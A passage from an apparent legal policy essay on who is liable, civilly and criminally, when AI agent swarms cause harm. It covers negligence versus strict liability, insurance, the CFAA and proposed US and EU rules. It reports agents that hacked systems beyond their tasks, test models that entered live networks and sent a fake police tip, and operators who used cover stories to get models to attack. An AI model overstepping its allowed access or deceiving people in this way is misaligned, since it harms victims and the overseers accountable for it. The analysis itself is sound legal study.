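The law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clear, after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that it might exclude such evidence.

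The freelancer therefore can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent collecting sales leads would guess a password. The two arguments are very similar, but the second can be tested against evidence, and each publicised incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, makes it weaker. Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of poor safeguards.

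### Does tort law need new rules for agents?

Herbosch argues that tort law, which governs compensation for harm outside contracts, needs adjustments but no overhaul, because courts already handle uncertain causes. For example, a patient who gets worse after treatment may not know whether to blame the doctor or the disease, and judges have developed ways to deal with that doubt. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies, also thinks existing law can address much of the problem, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

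The comparison with medicine is helpful, but patients usually know who treated them. Someone whose stolen records appear online may not know that a swarm took them, let alone whose it was. Herbosch also limits the analysis to AI that performs specific, targeted tasks and treats more general systems as hypothetical. Today's agents fit that description less well because they can switch from research to hacking within one job.

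Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), are optimistic for a different reason. An agent that books a flight has to go through the airline's software, which can check who sent the request, refuse it or limit the payment. They argue that such controls make rogue behaviour unlikely, and that humans should remain responsible for what their agents do. The controls work on agents that use the interfaces companies provide, but do less against agents that exploit unknown flaws, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or use stolen keys, as in GTG-50029.

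Kolt is more worried. Employers control human agents by rewarding good results, watching them and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may delegate to other agents.

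The law can make the operator pay for the harm and leave the operator to work out how to control the agents, much as it does with the owners of dangerous animals. It then doesn't have to influence the agents at all. This is a good approach if the operator can at least switch the swarm off and has enough money to fear a lawsuit.

Some harms may also leave nobody liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, with nobody held responsible under current law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This could happen if a careful operator's agent does something unforeseeable and its model has no provable defect. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for what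 their systems do.

### When several companies' agents are involved

Suppose the freelancer's lead agent runs on company X's model and passes a task to an agent from company Y, which calls another from company Z. Each does something reasonable with what it receives, but together they damage the database. In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that liability law isn't ready for this, because it assumes that somebody authorised a particular system to act.

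Product liability law has rules for assemblers who build other firms' parts into their products, but those rules assume the assembler chose the parts. Here the lead agent chose them while running, so X never knew its product would include parts from Y and Z. Employer-style liability has a similar problem because nobody approved the chain of delegation. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable together, but the victim has to show what each contributed, and most systems don't record enough of what passes between agents to prove it.

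Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. That objection seems wrong, since the law bars any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from raising the defence. The problem of proof is more serious, though courts have sometimes solved it by shifting the burden to the defendants. In a 1948 California Supreme Court case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that his shot hadn't. That case differs from this one because both hunters had been careless, while X, Y and Z might all have been careful.

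Srinivasan suggests that legislators could make the companies jointly liable, divide the damages by fault, or presume that the lead agent's developer is mainly responsible. All three options divide the damages among developers. In a human-operated swarm, the operator is a simpler choice, because that one person set the goal, switched on the lead agent and expected to profit. Making the operator pay first would spare the victim from having to work out which companies were responsible. The operator could then try to recover money from X, Y and Z.

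### A million tasks a day

Negligence law can allow a harmful swarm to keep operating even when the evidence is perfect. Suppose a swarm performs 1 million tasks a day, and each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10,000 in damage to a stranger's property.

- **Losses per day:** 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10
- **Expected harm per day:** 10 × $10,000 = $100,000
- **Expected harm per task:** $100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 cents

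The operator could pay 20 cents a task for a second model to check every action, which would halve the risk and prevent 5 cents of harm per task. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The second model would cost $200,000 a day and prevent $50,000 of harm, so under this test omitting it isn't negligent. If no cheaper precaution exists, the operator owes the ten daily victims nothing.

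Now suppose the operator makes a profit of 8 cents a task, or $80,000 a day, while strangers lose $100,000 a day. If nobody else benefits, the swarm does $20,000 more harm than good every day, and the operator has no financial reason to stop.

Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the amount of harm depends on how carefully people do something and on how much of it they do. Under negligence law, liability depends mostly on care. A driver who obeys every rule isn't negligent for taking pointless trips, though each trip adds some risk. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm their activity causes however careful they were, so they have a reason to do less of it.

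Under strict liability, the swarm's operator would pay $100,000 a day to earn $80,000, and would stop. If some tasks were more profitable than others, the operator might continue with the best ones. Suppose 200,000 of the tasks earn 30 cents each and the other 800,000 earn only 2.5 cents, which still averages 8 cents:

| | All 1 million tasks | Only the best 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily profit before compensation | $80,000 | $60,000 |
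| Daily harm to strangers | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Operator's result under negligence | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Operator's result under strict liability | –$20,000 | $40,000 |

The operator runs everything under negligence but only the profitable fifth under strict liability. Running only that fifth also leaves everyone best off overall.

The problem is older than AI, but swarms make it larger. A person doing 100 of these tasks a day by hand would cause one loss in just under three years, and few people would think of banning the work. The swarm takes the same care with each task but does so many that it causes ten losses a day. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger from agents.

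Strict liability has a weakness too, because the operator may bear all the costs of an activity while other people get some of the benefits. Herbosch counts this among the few features of AI that justify adjusting the law. If customers gain 5 cents from each task beyond what they pay, the swarm produces 13 cents of benefit for 10 cents of harm, so it should continue. The operator could charge those customers 3 cents more. The problem arises mainly when the benefits go to people who don't pay, as when agents find and report flaws in free software.

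### Is it careless to run the swarm at all?

A court could apply Hand's test to the whole swarm instead of to each precaution. Switching the swarm off would cost 8 cents of profit per task and prevent 10 cents of harm, so under the test it is careless to keep running it. The victims could then recover their losses under ordinary negligence law.

According to Shavell, courts rarely consider whether someone did too much of an activity because they would have to know what it is worth to that person. No judge can value everybody's car trips. A swarm is easier to assess because the AI provider's bills show roughly how much work it did and the operator's accounts show the profit. After a month with 300 losses, a jury could reasonably decide that a sensible person would have stopped.

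This answer works well when harm is frequent and someone has tracked it. It is less useful for a rare disaster, which may happen before anyone has figures to show the swarm wasn't worth the risk. A victim who has lost $10,000 is also unlikely to hire an economist, though many victims could sue together.

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The activity usually has to remain very risky despite reasonable care, and it can't be something people commonly do. A swarm that causes ten losses a day may meet the first condition, but it will be less likely to meet the second as agents become ordinary office software.

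### An operator with $50,000

Strict liability stops the swarm only if the operator expects to pay. Suppose the operator runs it through a company that pays out its profits every evening and never keeps more than $50,000. The swarm does an average of $50,000 in damage every 12 hours. After 30 days, the victims are owed about $3 million, and the company can pay less than 2% of it. Meanwhile, the owner has received $2.4 million. Courts can sometimes take back such payments or hold the owner personally liable, but the victims would need to bring further claims and find the money.

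Lawyers call a defendant with too few assets to pay the damages "judgment-proof". Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take part in risky activities. The effect is strongest when harm is rare and large. If the ten daily losses were replaced by a single $10 million loss about once every 100 days, the expected harm would still be 10 cents a task, but an operator with at most $50,000 to lose would expect to lose only $500 a day, or a twentieth of a cent a task. That operator wouldn't pay even 1 cent a task for a precaution that halves the risk, although it would save strangers 5 cents a task.

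Doing a million tasks a day used to take thousands of employees, and a business of that size usually had assets, insurance and a reputation to protect. An operator can now do the same amount of work with a laptop and a small bank balance, and could cause damage on the same scale without being able to pay for it.

It is even harder to collect damages from criminals. The victims of the hacker on Cairn, for example, don't know who to name in a lawsuit. Victims therefore have a strong reason to sue the developer, who is easy to find and usually has far more money. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators in a statement that existing liability law works well in some respects but "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI".

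### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that first go on sale or into service after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect even if it was careful. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

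The Directive can also apply to some operators, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A freelancer who builds a swarm and runs it for paying clients could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, alongside the developer of a defective model inside it. A hobbyist probably has a defence because the rules cover commercial activity. The rules also exclude free and open-source software that developers supply outside a business, which could protect some people who publish open-weight models.

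The Directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. A person could claim the cost of restoring family photos that an agent deleted, but the company with the damaged customer database couldn't claim for its loss. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so 200,000 people who each lost $6,000 to theft by a swarm couldn't use it to recover their money.

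When somebody uses a model for a deliberate attack, the manufacturer can't reduce the victim's compensation just because a criminal also contributed. But the victim first has to show that the model was defective. Its ability to write hacking software is probably not enough to show that, but a failure to refuse plainly criminal orders might be.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims prove that AI users or developers were at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims against operators still depend on each country's law.

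### American proposals

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) Act. In the title of her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promises to hold "AI developers accountable for harms caused by their agents". The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

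A law like this could affect operators through the prices developers charge. If the developer had to pay for the million-task swarm's damage, it would need to charge about 10 cents more per task. The operator makes only 8 cents per task and would stop, even with just $50,000 in the bank. The law would work well only if the developer knew which customers were dangerous, because charging everyone the same amount would make careful customers pay for reckless ones. Higher prices also wouldn't affect an operator who downloads an open-weight model, since that operator pays the developer nothing.

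The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that any legislature could adopt. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, more than 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could add up the harm over any 12 months, which avoids the difficulty created by the words "single incident" in SB 53. The summary mentions no exception for harm caused under human supervision. Developers who release a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

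The bill's $1 billion threshold would exclude most swarms. At $100,000 a day, the million-task swarm does about $37 million of damage a year, so it would take 28 of them on one model to pass the threshold, assuming the victims could combine their losses. The bill also exempts deployers and end users from its new liability, though people could still sue them for negligence. The Institute's reason is that developers control a model's design, training data and testing, and currently use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. The bill would cancel clauses that require others to cover a frontier developer's losses. That protects start-ups, but it could also stop a developer from using its contract to recover money from a reckless operator.

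Two U.S. Senate bills would apply to operators. The *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That helps victims get paid, but it may let a careless operator leave the case because the developer can pay. The other bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by agents, with civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

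| Law or proposal | Status | What it does | Does it reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force in California | Removes the autonomy defence; the victim still has to prove the case | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers new products after December 9, 2026 | Makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of carelessness | Only if the operator counts as a manufacturer |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Makes developers pay even if they took reasonable care | No, it targets developers |
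| Model bill | Proposal | Makes frontier developers pay for catastrophes | No, it exempts users and deployers |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Creates claims against developers and deployers | Yes, for misuse or unauthorised changes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill | Creates liability for hacking by agents | Yes |

### Can insurance cover the bill?

Insurance could pay the victims of an operator who has only $50,000. But Shavell pointed out that people with few assets have little reason to buy it. Full coverage for the million-task swarm would cost at least $100,000 a day, and nobody would pay that to protect $50,000.

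Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. The premium would have much the same effect as strict liability. A premium above 10 cents a task would exceed the operator's profit, so the swarm wouldn't run. A swarm with better safeguards might get a lower premium and still run. For this to work, the insurer has to know how many tasks the agents perform and how the operator controls them. Otherwise an insured operator has less reason to be careful, because somebody else pays for the damage.

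Insurers may not want to cover swarms. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Insurers can readily cover ten separate $10,000 losses a day, because the total is fairly predictable. Thousands of swarms that use the same model are much harder to cover, because one flaw could cause losses in all of them at once.

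An operator's insurance also does little for victims of deliberate harm. California law, for example, doesn't let an insurer cover losses that its customer causes wilfully, so a thief's victims couldn't claim on the thief's policy. Businesses at risk of attack by swarms can buy their own cyber insurance, which may pay even if nobody finds the operator. They would then be paying for the damage through their premiums.

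## Can criminal law reach the operator?

An operator who orders a swarm to break into a company is guilty of an ordinary crime, however many agents the swarm has. Prosecutors have a harder job when the order was vague and the operator never asked how the agents carried it out, because most serious crimes require proof of what the defendant intended or knew.

The main American law for these cases is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the anti-hacking law at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. If courts treat swarms as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant, the operator would count as the person accessing every computer the agents enter. A prosecutor would still have to prove the operator's state of mind.

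### What a prosecutor has to prove

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists the main CFAA offences. It is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information, to gain access in order to defraud someone, or to knowingly send code and thereby intentionally cause damage. A further offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage".

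Four states of mind matter for swarms:

- **Intention:** the person's purpose is to do the thing in question.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware of a fact, or is practically certain that a result will follow.
- **Wilful blindness:** the person believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Courts generally treat this as knowledge.
- **Recklessness:** the person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway without a good reason.

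The recklessness offence may not catch careless operators, because the access must be intentional and only the damage can be reckless. A careless operator may not have wanted the agents to enter anybody's computer. Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, still think a company could plausibly face charges under the offence for switching off a model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet.

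One of their precedents, the conviction of Robert Morris, shows the limit. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It copied itself far more often than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he hadn't meant to cause damage. The ruling would help prosecute an operator who ordered a break-in and whose agents then did more harm than the operator wanted. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, so the ruling helps much less if the operator never wanted a break-in.

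Suppose an operator's 500 agents break into a rival company and copy its customer database. The break-in is the same in each version of this case, but the operator's order is different.

### "Break into this company"

Giving this order is easy to prosecute. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, treats the agent as an instrument and looks for criminal intent in the person who set the goal. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the operator typed any of the commands.

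The operator doesn't have to choose the victim either. The hacker on Cairn may never have looked at the list of online shops. Someone who intends to enter shops' computers without permission has the necessary intent, whichever shops the agents pick.

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that tells the attorney general to prioritise these cases. According to Cohen and colleagues, the order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully and then use that data for a crime. It creates no new offence, but existing law is sufficient here.

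### "Get me this data by any means"

This order doesn't mention hacking, and the agents may be able to carry it out lawfully by buying a similar list from a data broker or collecting names from public web pages. The Ninth Circuit suggested in 2022 that copying pages open to everyone probably isn't unauthorised access.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant was "aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. Circumstances can prove that awareness. If the customer list exists only on the rival's private servers, and the rival has already refused to sell it, the operator knows that almost any way of getting it involves a break-in, so an instruction to get it "by any means" looks like permission to commit one.

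If the operator claims not to have known, the prosecutor can argue wilful blindness. In the leading Supreme Court case, from 2011, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. Under the court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

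An operator who tells the agents "don't tell me how you got it" or sets their logs to delete themselves probably meets both conditions, but one who just didn't read the logs may meet neither. Unread logs are normal in a large swarm and don't prove that the operator was avoiding the truth.

### "Maximise revenue"

Here the operator didn't ask for the database. The agents decided that a rival's customers were good sales prospects, and then that breaking into the database was the quickest way to find them.

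Alston & Bird would ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough, given the order and what the operator knew about the agents' abilities. That sounds more like a test for negligence. In the deep fryer case, the Supreme Court held that recklessness and negligence both fall short of wilful blindness, so an operator who should have foreseen the break-in but didn't probably isn't guilty under the CFAA.

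The size of the swarm gives prosecutors one more argument. Suppose the operator knows from earlier runs that each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a break-in. The 500 agents do 200 tasks each, or 100,000 in total.

- **Expected break-ins:** 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10
- **Chance of no break-ins:** (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about 1 in 22,000, if the tasks are independent

The operator is therefore practically certain that the swarm will break into somebody's computer, and practical certainty about a result usually counts as knowledge. But courts are reluctant to apply that rule when the certainty comes only from a large number of events. A company that builds skyscrapers for 30 years can be practically certain that some workers will get hurt, and nobody would charge it with knowingly injuring them. A judge might see the swarm differently if the operator could have easily blocked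 the break-ins. That argument would be new, and it would be harder to win because the CFAA requires *intentional* access.

The operator's position changes once an agent reports a break-in. The first break-in might be an accident. But if the operator reads in a summary that the agents used a recovered administrator's password to find 4,000 customers, and lets them carry on, the operator will find it hard to deny intending the later ones.

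This gives a dishonest operator a reason not to read the reports. In criminal law, close supervision also makes the operator easier to convict, whereas under California's SB 53 it can take a crime outside the developer's reporting duties. The swarms that SB 53's autonomy condition excludes are therefore often the ones prosecutors can deal with best, provided they find out about them.

### A lawful task that an agent completes by hacking

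The freelancer whose agents were collecting sales leads is in an even better position. The order was lawful, and if the freelancer also blocked login pages and tested the agents, a prosecutor has no intention, knowledge or wilful blindness to prove. The freelancer may owe the company compensation but hasn't committed a crime.

The same difficulty protects AI companies. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic disclosed a similar case soon afterwards, in which its models entered three organisations' live systems during tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic had told the models they weren't connected to the internet, and that it blamed a configuration mistake for leaving them connected.

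Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees with Bailey, at least about repeat incidents. Kajunju argues that only the first company could honestly be surprised, and that after a second, third or fourth incident everyone knows what these systems can do.

That would be a strong argument in a negligence case. It is weaker in a criminal case, because someone who knows that agents sometimes break into computers knows about a risk, but doesn't necessarily know that their own agents will do it this week. Taking a known risk is recklessness, and the CFAA doesn't punish reckless access. The argument is stronger against an operator whose agents broke in last week and who restarted them without changing anything.

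Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something criminal with nobody liable. His warning applies most clearly to this kind of case, and it also covers crimes other than hacking. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to police during testing, and a person who knowingly did that could be charged with making a false report.

It may be acceptable for a careful operator to escape prison for harm nobody intended, since criminal punishment is supposed to require guilt and the victim's losses are a matter for civil courts. It is harder to defend letting off an operator who knew the agents had caused such harm before, removed the restrictions because they slowed the work, and ran the swarm again.

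### The Michael Smith case

When intent is clear, prosecutors don't need a law about AI. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. They accused him of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on services such as Spotify and Apple Music.

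The indictment reproduces some of Smith's own arithmetic from 2017. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners:

- **Fake listeners:** 52 × 20 = 1,040
- **Plays per day:** 1,040 × 636 songs each = 661,440
- **Royalties per day:** 661,440 × half a cent ≈ $3,307, or about $1.2 million a year

Streaming services look for songs with suspiciously high play counts, so Smith needed a huge catalogue to spread the plays across. Starting in 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a month. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million.

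He committed fraud by deceiving the services into paying for listeners who didn't exist. The fake listeners were simple programs that played songs, not AI agents, and it didn't matter that no human sat behind each account. Using more advanced software for the same deception would not give a swarm operator a stronger defence.

Smith did have human accomplices, though. According to the indictment, he emailed them about how to get around the services' fraud checks, and those emails are excellent evidence of intent. The charge he admitted was conspiracy, which also depends on having accomplices. If he had made the songs himself with a modern model and told nobody, prosecutors would have had to rely on the fraud charge and whatever records his software left.

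### When the accomplices are software

Conspiracy requires an agreement between people, and an operator's agents aren't people. In American federal courts, a defendant can't be guilty of conspiracy if the only other party was pretending to agree, as an undercover police officer would be. Many states do convict a defendant who believed the agreement was real, but their laws still refer to agreeing with another person.

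This matters partly because conspiracy lets police act early. Once two people agree to rob a bank and one of them hires a car, federal prosecutors can often charge both. A person planning alone has to get further, far enough for the law to recognise an attempt. With a swarm, that delay may be short, since an operator who has chosen a target, bought stolen passwords and started the agents has probably attempted the crime already, but the agents may finish it within hours.

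Under *Pinkerton v. United States*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision, each member of a federal conspiracy can also be guilty of crimes that the others commit to further the plan, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. If a gang boss orders members to steal one company's data, and one of them also hacks the company's accountants to get a password, the boss can be guilty of the second break-in without having ordered it or known about it. If an agent does the same thing, there is no conspiracy, so the prosecutor has to prove that the operator intended the second break-in or wilfully caused it. An operator who gives a vague order is therefore harder to convict of that break-in than a gang boss who gives the same order.

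Some offences and penalties require a minimum number of people. The federal offence of running an illegal gambling business requires at least five. The "continuing criminal enterprise" offence, aimed at drug bosses, requires at least five people besides the boss. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for someone who leads a criminal activity with five or more participants. They define a participant as a person who is criminally responsible for the offence, so 500 agents do not count as participants.

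| What prosecutors can use | Against the leader of 50 hackers | Against one person with 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy charge | Yes | No, unless another person joined in |
| Guilt for others' foreseeable crimes | Yes | No |
| Longer sentence for leading a group | Yes | No |
| Testimony from a member of the group | Often | No, though logs may survive |
| Hacking, fraud and identity theft charges | Yes | Yes |
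| Longer sentence for a larger loss | Yes | Yes |

The laws in the last two rows fill many of the gaps left by the others. An operator who uses stolen API keys can be charged for that alone, and identity theft connected with certain other crimes adds a mandatory two years to the sentence. Wire fraud covers a whole "scheme", so a prosecutor could treat 200,000 thefts as parts of one plan without having to argue, as under SB 53, that they were "a single incident".

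Fraud sentences also depend heavily on the amount of money lost. Under the 2025 federal guidelines, which judges must consider but don't have to follow, wire fraud starts at level 7, which means zero to six months for a first offender. A loss above $550 million adds 30 levels, so the operator who steals $1.2 billion with 400 agents would be at level 37. For a first offender, that means 17½ to almost 22 years, before any other adjustments.

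Leading a gang of five or more would add another four levels, for a range of 27 to almost 34 years. Having no accomplices could therefore shorten the operator's sentence by around ten years. But the amount stolen already raises the sentence from a few months to about two decades, however many people took part.

However, loss is a poor measure of some harms. The activist behind GTG-50029 published searchable records of people's political opinions. Under the guidelines, loss includes what the victims of a hack spend on investigating and repairing it, but a person whose employer finds out how they vote may have no loss that a court can easily put a dollar figure on.

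### The Senate hearing and the AI Agent Accountability Act

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Johnson reports that one witness, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm, invited senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of OpenAI's incidents, and said the result "would read like a criminal indictment".

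The comparison is effective, but employees have intentions of their own, so prosecutors can charge an employee even if the employer is innocent. When an agent does the same thing, there is no employee to charge. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm accepted that the need to prove intent could limit hacking charges, and pointed to consumer protection law and civil lawsuits as other ways to hold companies accountable. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested amending the CFAA so that victims could sue both developers and deployers when an agent attacks them.

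Most of the hearing concerned agents that nobody had ordered to attack, but one example was closer to a human-operated attack. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, with more than 2,800 attempted attacks on login credentials.

A day later Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would amend the CFAA and create criminal and civil liability for two groups. Developers would be liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they know, or have reason to know, that their agents can hack. Operators would be liable in some cases where their agents recklessly cause damage or loss, but published descriptions of that clause differ in an important way:

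| Description of the operator clause | Would it cover the "maximise revenue" operator? |
|---|---|
| The operator knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Yes, if a court accepts that software can be reckless |
| The operator knows the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage | Only if the operator knew this beforehand |
| The operator deploys the agent recklessly | Yes, if the operator ignored a serious risk |

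*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) gives the broad version in the top row. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that summarizes the bill more fully, gives the narrower one. Roll Call's account of Hawley's plans, from just before the announcement, matches the bottom row.

The narrow version would add little, because an operator who knows that the agents will break into computers and runs them anyway is already close to guilty under existing law. The broad version raises the odd question of whether an agent was aware of a risk, since recklessness means ignoring a known risk. A court might find something like awareness in an agent's written reasoning, as with the Hugging Face agent that paused before going ahead. But many agents leave no such record, and it seems strange for a person's guilt to depend on what a program wrote. Reckless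 deployment would best fit an operator who has seen the agents break in before and restarts them unchanged.

The developer's part of the bill is stricter. "Reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, which is unusual for a crime that can lead to prison, and 葉 reports Murphy's view that executives could be imprisoned. Large developers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills. Trials would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer could face charges alongside a thief who got past weak safeguards, even though only the thief intended the crime.

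Bailey doubts that rewriting the CFAA for agents would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology. The bill's prospects are also uncertain. Graham reported in early October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse described only plans to introduce it. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. At the hearing, other Republicans mostly stressed competition with China, and Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

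### Finding the operator and proving the case

A prosecutor first needs a defendant, and stolen keys or a hacked network can lead investigators to an innocent person. Investigators can often learn more about the operator by other means, as Anthropic did with the undergraduates in GTG-10007, but knowing what kind of person the operator is doesn't give them a name for an arrest warrant.

Several of the best-documented operators also appear to live in China. The CFAA can cover attacks launched from abroad, so the problem is usually arresting the suspect. China doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial. Charges can still make it risky for a suspect to travel. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man wanted for hacking, in Milan in July 2025. France also refuses to extradite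 its citizens to the United States, but it can try them itself, so a French operator would be at greater risk of prosecution than a Chinese one.

Even with a suspect in custody, the prosecutor has to prove who gave the order and what they meant by it. The best evidence is usually the order itself, if it is still in the AI provider's logs. A cover story also helps prove intent, because an operator who falsely told the model that the attack was a security test must have expected it to refuse otherwise. An operator who used a downloaded model may have deleted the only record of the order and the cover story.

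Honest businesses are likely to have much better records than criminals. Alston & Bird advises businesses to keep prompts, approvals and activity logs, and Cohen and colleagues note that a documented risk assessment can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But prosecutors can use the same records to convict a company if they show that managers understood the danger and ignored it. When agents break into a system while carrying out a vague order, prosecutors may therefore have more evidence against a careful company that documented the risks than against a criminal who deleted everything except the instruction "maximise revenue".

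## What could close the gaps, and at what cost?

Existing rules leave three sizeable gaps. A developer may not have to report crimes that a customer closely supervises. A careless operator with a lawful purpose often has no duties until something goes wrong. A criminal who uses stolen keys may be impossible to identify. At least five remedies are possible. Each would help with one or two of these gaps, but none would do much about a small swarm that runs on a downloaded model.

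### Rules that don't depend on who was in charge

The cheapest change would be to rewrite the autonomy conditions in California's SB 53 and the matching laws in New York and Illinois, so that a human's supervision no longer keeps a cyberattack or a mass theft out of the definition of catastrophic risk. The following wording is only an illustration and doesn't come from any bill:

> A frontier model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, whether or not a person directs, supervises or approves what the model does. Losses from one scheme or course of conduct count as a single incident.

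This would cover the operator who steals $1.2 billion with 400 agents, whether that operator reads every result or leaves the agents unattended. The developer would no longer have to guess from its logs whether anyone was supervising them.

The words "carries out" keep the duty fairly narrow. If the law said "assists" instead, a developer might have to report any billion-dollar fraud in which an accountant used a chatbot to polish emails. Some cases would still be borderline, such as an agent that writes an attack program for a person to launch.

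Some autonomy conditions should stay. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from important decisions that a machine makes alone, so the absence of a human is part of the harm. Theft is different because the victim loses the same money whether or not a human is directing the agents.

California has precedents for leaving out an autonomy condition. AB 316 has none, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 had none for cyberattacks.

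New wording alone wouldn't lead to reports of the swarms seen so far, because they fall well short of SB 53's harm thresholds. To get those reports, a legislature would need a lower reporting threshold, such as break-ins at ten organisations by one account or linked group of accounts. That would cover GTG-50029, the attack in Mexico and the hacker on Cairn, provided the developer could link the break-ins to its customers.

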